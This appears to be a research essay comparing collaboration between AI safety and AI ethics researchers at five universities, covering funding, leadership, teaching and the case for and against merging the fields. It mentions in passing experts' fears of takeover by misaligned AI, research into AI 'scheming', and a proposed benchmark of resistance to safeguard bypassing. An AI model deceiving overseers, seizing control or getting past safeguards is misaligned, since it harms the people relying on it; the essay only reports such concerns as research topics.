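In *More Than "If Time Allows"* (2020), Natalie Garrett, Nathan Beard and Casey Fiesler recorded which ethical topics instructors included in 31 stand-alone AI ethics classes at 22 American universities and 20 technical AI courses at 12. The same method could show how often courses today cover both safety and ethics, but it can't show what students learned or whether the courses changed what they went on to research.

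The Leverhulme Centre advertises its MPhil with comments from three former students. One said the freedom of the course made her want to do a PhD. Another got a job at the AI Safety Institute and said the centre had helped him connect topics that specialists often missed. The third praised her fellow students' variety of backgrounds and views. An ethics degree can evidently lead to a safety job, but a university picks such comments to attract applicants, so the selection problem that affects the institutes applies to their students too.

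Cambridge is well placed to gather better evidence on whether its ethics MPhil changes students' interests. All applicants submit a research proposal of up to 500 words and two writing samples, and all graduates have written a dissertation. The university could ask someone to sort the proposals and dissertations into safety, ethics, both and neither, without telling them which documents are which. If many students who proposed research in one field wrote dissertations that joined the two, that would be some evidence that the degree had changed their interests. Rejected applicants would make a rough comparison group, because the university could check what those who went elsewhere later published.

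## What might explain the differences between the centres

The three tests of shared work give these results for the five places.

| Place | Joint projects | Shared hiring | Mixed teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | A programme run by two centres, mostly on safety; a paper by the heads of both | No evidence found | Safety and ethics researchers taught on the same master's degree |
| Oxford | No evidence found between the two institutes; one 2021 paper from the Future of Humanity Institute's network | No evidence found; one researcher worked at both institutes in separate posts | No evidence found |
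| Stanford | A textbook on alignment and fairness; a method for judging the risks of open models | No evidence found | A governance course covering both subjects, with four teachers |
| Mila | A group on bias and dangerous behaviour, organised by IVADO | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| Toronto | A project on AI and long-term well-being, without either safety chair | No evidence found | No evidence found |

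The centres differ mainly in their teaching and in how closely their joint projects connect the two subjects. Something may have happened even where the entry is "No evidence found", especially in the hiring column, because universities seldom name their appointment committees.

Five cases are too few to rank five explanations, especially since centres with different donors usually also have different leaders and specialities. But a case can count against an explanation if researchers worked together where it predicts separation, or stayed separate where it predicts collaboration.

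### Money for a single subject

A donor who funds only safety research or only fairness research leaves nobody with paid time to learn about the other. Mila is a good place to look for this effect because it has long received safety grants. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) records a grant of $2.4 million over four years for technical research on potential risks from advanced AI. Two-thirds went to Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal, and the rest to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill.

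Mila received a grant for safety research about six years before Bengio decided to devote himself to catastrophic risk. Four months after the grant, the Université de Montréal began work on the Montreal Declaration, a large ethics project, but the grant paid only for safety. A further grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research*, provided $2 million over two years, raising the yearly amount from $0.6 million to $1 million, again for safety alone. Stanford looks similar, since Open Philanthropy supported existential-risk programmes there while other donors paid for the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

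Open Philanthropy gave Mila about $238,000 to work with the Université de Montréal and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on whether AI systems could be conscious and deserve moral consideration. The grant covered postdocs, students, publications and workshops. The subject falls outside both AI safety and AI ethics as most people define them. Still, a funder concerned about catastrophic risk paid for institutes in two countries to collaborate because the project was designed that way. A donor could fund collaboration on fairness and loss of control in the same way.

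Flexible funding hasn't reliably led to joint work either. The Leverhulme grant left Cambridge free to combine alignment and fairness, but the centre gave them separate projects with separate leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a $1 million grant that let the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) fund a director for five years. CSER said it could not have recruited Matthew Connelly to the post without the money. But Connelly's interests ranged far beyond AI, and the university was looking for a successor about eighteen months after he started.

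The Survival and Flourishing Fund also doesn't fit this explanation neatly. It supported AI: Futures and Responsibility, the mostly safety-focused programme at Cambridge, but Longterm Wiki also lists a grant from the fund to a fairness researcher's lab at Cornell. A donor-advised fund of the same name gave US$480,000 to Seth Lazar's Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which works on both subjects.

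The overall balance of funding between the two fields is harder to establish. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups, including universities, that work on the transition to very powerful AI. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.) In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, who studies the safety community, says the belief in building artificial general intelligence to solve social problems attracts far more money than work on AI's everyday harms. She gives no figures, and money for building such a system isn't the same as money for making it safe.

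Earmarked funding helps explain where each subject is based, including why LawZero could grow outside Mila. It explains much less about whether researchers who already work near each other choose to collaborate.

### What leaders say about risk

HAI's promise to serve the whole university may have shaped its 2024 seed grants more than its leaders' views on risk did. None of the grants concerned extinction, which fits the views of Fei-Fei Li and James Landay, who played it down. But the grants also included little on AI ethics, which a director worried about present harms ought to want.

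Cambridge is harder to explain by its leaders' views. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, while running two neighbouring centres there, argued in print that safety and ethics were connected. If leaders' views were decisive, their staff should have written many papers together, but there is little sign of any. In Toronto, David Lie made AI safety the main aim of his directorship. This gave safety researchers a prominent place but did not obviously lead them to write with the institute's ethics researchers.

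A centre's leaders also don't need to agree with each other. Dhanya Sridhar and Bengio could lead IVADO's safety group together despite their dispute over extinction. An institute's director can decide that the next chair will be in safety, but whoever takes it will still choose their own co-authors.

A director's views may also reflect a centre's focus rather than determine it. A university that wants to be known for safety will look for a director who talks about safety, so others may have chosen the focus before the director arrived.

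### Posts and rules that require joint work

None of the five places has an obvious post that requires working with both communities, so this explanation remains largely untested. The institutes do have related requirements. For example, Toronto has a target for publications that scientists co-write with scholars from the humanities or social sciences, and HAI requires grant applicants to discuss the ethical problems their project might cause. Neither requires a safety researcher and an ethics researcher to work together.

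Roytburg and Miller propose conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that would require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. Mixed panels would judge the results so that authors would not be penalised for working across disciplines. Like Toronto's target, this requirement could be met by two authors from different disciplines who both work on ethics. A rule would work better if it specified the research problem, such as how a safeguard against misuse affects minority users.

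Gillian Hadfield's present job fits this explanation more closely. Her research group, the Normativity Lab, lists her as professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, with posts in the engineering school and the School of Government and Policy. But she was combining law with alignment before she became director in Toronto. A post like this can help a university attract someone who already does both, but that isn't evidence that the post changed anyone's research.

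Researchers have also worked across the two fields without being required to. "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" has 22 authors from many institutions, and no single university can have required them to write it. A requirement to collaborate may still help younger researchers, who have more to lose if nobody in their home department values their work. It may equally lead to papers in which one author adds a paragraph about fairness to satisfy a rule.

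### Shared disciplines and methods

People who disagree about extinction risk can still use the same methods. This fits IVADO's safety group, where computer scientists treat bias as something to measure and correct in a model. It also fits much of the joint writing at Cambridge, where philosophers and policy researchers could debate priorities without knowing how to train a neural network.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a pattern that supports this. Papers that address the other field tend to discuss values and rules, and contribute fewer engineering methods than papers that ignore it. Among the papers they classed as critical bridging, 47% discuss discrimination, exclusion or toxic output as a risk, compared with 35% of the disengaged papers. Methods for making systems fairer appear in at most 25% of papers in any of the three rarer groups, compared with 30% of disengaged ones. These individual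 differences aren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but many others fit the same pattern.

At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and the ethics institute were both in the philosophy faculty but produced no visible joint programme. The hiring freeze makes Oxford a poor test of whether collaboration depends on a shared discipline. Toronto is a better test, because Lie and the legal scholar Lisa Austin have collaborated closely despite working in different disciplines. Their shared interest in privacy suggests that a common problem can make up for different training, but safety and ethics researchers often have neither a common problem nor similar training.

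Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether some of the tension between the fields comes from their different mixes of disciplines rather than from moral disagreement. If so, an institute might achieve more by teaching people each other's methods than by asking them to debate their priorities.

### A few people who connect the groups

Almost every joint item in the table depends on one or two people. Cambridge had Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford paper involved Carina Prunkl, and in Toronto the philosopher Karina Vold works on both subjects. Several of them already combined the two subjects when they arrived. This explanation fits most of the cases, though it is slightly circular, because one finds joint work by looking for the people who did it.

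Toronto is evidence against a strict version of the stronger claim, that the link ends when the person leaves. Hadfield has gone to Johns Hopkins, but The Normativity Lab lists Rebekah Gelpí, who studies social norms and coordination, as a postdoc at both Johns Hopkins and the Schwartz Reisman Institute. One postdoc is a weak connection between two universities, but it has outlasted Hadfield's directorship. The Paris study of laboratory moves also found that existing partners could keep working together after they separated.

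Departures may harm future collaborations more than existing ones. Two established co-authors can continue by email, but a doctoral student who arrives the following year won't meet the person who might have introduced them to a collaborator. If so, old partnerships should survive while new ones become rarer, and the change would take years to show up in publications.

### Groups led by one person

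Seth Lazar's MINT Lab does, on a small scale, much of what the large institutes advertise. Lazar was a general co-chair of the ethics conference FAccT in 2022, according to PhilPeople's *Seth Lazar*, and in 2024 he gave a keynote on catastrophic risk at a European workshop on algorithmic fairness. The lab's publications include an index of how unequally power is distributed among those who build, control and are affected by AI, and a paper arguing that autonomous military hacking systems could lead to catastrophe. One of its doctoral students joined MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers.

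Of the 23 people listed on the lab's website, ten are visitors and 16 have philosophy among their disciplines. This fits the idea that shared methods make it easier to work across existential-risk and AI ethics research. The lab's list of 34 affiliates is also more informative than most, since at least six of them have written with Lazar.

No single donor could easily set the lab's agenda. The US$480,000 grant was for "sociotechnical AI safety", which MINT Lab describes as combining several disciplines with technical research on AI systems that act without immediate supervision. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave US$1 million for work on AI agents and their effects on society. Australia's national research council, an insurer and the Australian National University together gave A$945,000 for a project on responsible insurance. MINT Lab's *Seth Lazar* also lists Google and OpenAI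 as funders, so the lab faces some of the same questions about independence as Toronto's safety chairs.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are an even smaller example, two researchers with suitable interests who produced one of the main studies of the divide without an institute of hundreds. Kasirzadeh belongs to two departments at Carnegie Mellon University, philosophy and one that studies software and society, and also lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Schmidt Sciences helped pay for her part of the study through its AI2050 programme. The same programme gave Lazar's lab US$50,000 for workshops, according to MINT Lab's *Schmidt Sciences AI 2050 Normative Philosophy of Computing Grant*.

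Large institutes can still offer small labs rooms, students and specialists that a visiting philosopher would struggle to find alone. MINT Lab held a doctoral colloquium at Oxford in March 2023 and a workshop on sociotechnical safety at HAI that November. A large institute can also employ people who disagree with its leader, whereas someone building a small lab has good reason to recruit people who like its approach.

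A university can easily lose a group that depends on one person, as happened when MINT Lab moved from Canberra to Johns Hopkins in January 2025. Permanent chairs in both subjects would also give a university the advantage of still having someone to supervise the students after such a move. Lazar and Hadfield, who both work across the two subjects, now belong to Johns Hopkins's School of Government and Policy, so it may soon be possible to see what happens when two such people become colleagues.

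### The safety community outside the university

An institute that wants its safety researchers to mix with others has to compete with a community they may already belong to. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discusses the future of humanity on internet forums. The student uses the forums to choose a career in AI risk and, later, to find research papers to read after work at a technology company. By then, much the same people have given the student a moral purpose, technical ideas and professional advice.

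Ahmed and colleagues use "epistemic community" for a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that how this community recruits people and how it produces research reinforce each other. Money also matters, and in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund backed many of the community's people and projects, but the community continued after the fund dissolved. If its members can find colleagues, readers and jobs without a university, they can easily decline seminar invitations from a neighbouring institute.

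Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the ethics community, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that nobody has yet produced an equivalent analysis of it. Ethics researchers may have their own forums, loyalties and unspoken rules. The study also appeared in a journal issue with a critical purpose, whose editors say in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. Ahmed's observations may still be accurate, but a sympathetic observer might have noticed different things. A second project by Ahmed and her colleagues, on how alignment researchers work from day to day, could show more directly when those researchers look outside their field for help. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, announced a talk on the project.

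A large institute can host people with different views. Ahmed, a critic of the safety community, held a fellowship at HAI, according to the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe. Vael Gates also spoke at HAI, arguing for taking existential risk seriously.

A different set of interviews suggests that the safety community is less uniform than outsiders might think. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them opposed the standard views than expected. McLean had asked them to say what mistakes their community had made and to give their own views instead of deferring to others. People may well disagree in private interviews and still defer to one another when they choose a research topic.

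### Why separation may be better

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more work on shared problems, but they also give a serious argument for leaving the communities separate. Separate groups can follow independent lines of research, and a forced synthesis might dilute both.

A simple calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose a safety group and an ethics group each have a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw in a new AI system. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

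1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%

Suppose existential-risk and ethics researchers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw, which gives a 51% chance that at least one group notices it. If they come to share the same assumptions, and so notice and miss the same flaws, the chance falls to 30%. Talking to each other would have to raise that chance above 51% to make up for the lost independence. It might do that for a problem that needs both kinds of expertise, but probably not for a narrow bug in one field's methods.

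Merging the two kinds of research could dilute them. A fairness researcher who has to mention extinction in every grant proposal has less room to discuss fairness, and the mention will probably be superficial. The better-funded field may also take over. If most of an institute's money comes from donors concerned about catastrophe, a merged programme could gradually redefine discrimination as a minor kind of safety problem, and ethics researchers would lose the independence that let them criticise safety research.

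Working separately also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent safety researcher, told Transformer that it is much easier to work with people he already knows than to vet strangers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years may reasonably not want to spend a year learning sociology.

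The argument from diversity is weaker if the members of each community think alike. Transformer cites a warning that safety researchers who look for "scheming" in AI may repeat the mistakes of scientists who, half a century ago, read too much into apes' use of language. A close-knit group of worried people can easily see what it expects to see, and separating it from its critics makes that error harder to correct. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) rejects the picture of two opposed camps. If researchers hold many combinations of views, dividing an institute into a safety half and an ethics half may hide more diversity than it preserves.

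### Problems that fall between the fields

The main reply to the case for separation is that some problems belong to neither group, so nobody works on them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of safeguards that interfere with each other. They cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety engineer could therefore count a filter as a success while a fairness researcher later finds that it has made the model biased. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone, so two teams that each work on one of these goals may produce solutions that don't work together.

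Another neglected problem is the behaviour of many AI systems at once. Safety researchers have pointed out that individually safe systems can still do harm when they interact, and ethics researchers have noticed that systems built from the same components may all fail in the same way. These concerns are closely related. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found plenty of papers on catastrophe and how to talk about it, but only six of the 163 papers in their three rarer groups deal with the behaviour of multiple systems.

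Safety and ethics researchers also duplicate some of each other's work. Both try to explain what models do, learn what people value, and help models cope with conditions that no longer resemble their training data, but they often use different terms and seldom build on each other's results. Transformer reports a similar complaint from researchers in language processing, who say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, keep reinventing existing methods because they don't take part in the usual academic venues. That dispute is between safety and language processing, but duplication between safety and ethics would have the same cause.

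Duplicated work can be useful, because two groups that independently reach the same answer give better evidence than one, provided someone eventually compares their results. Missed problems are a stronger reason than duplication for contact between the fields, because independent work won't solve a problem that each field leaves to the other.

Safety and fairness researchers can work together without merging their groups. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared test in which a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while also treating groups of people fairly. One researcher from each field could design the test in a few months, debate how to score a model that passes only one half, and then return to their separate groups.
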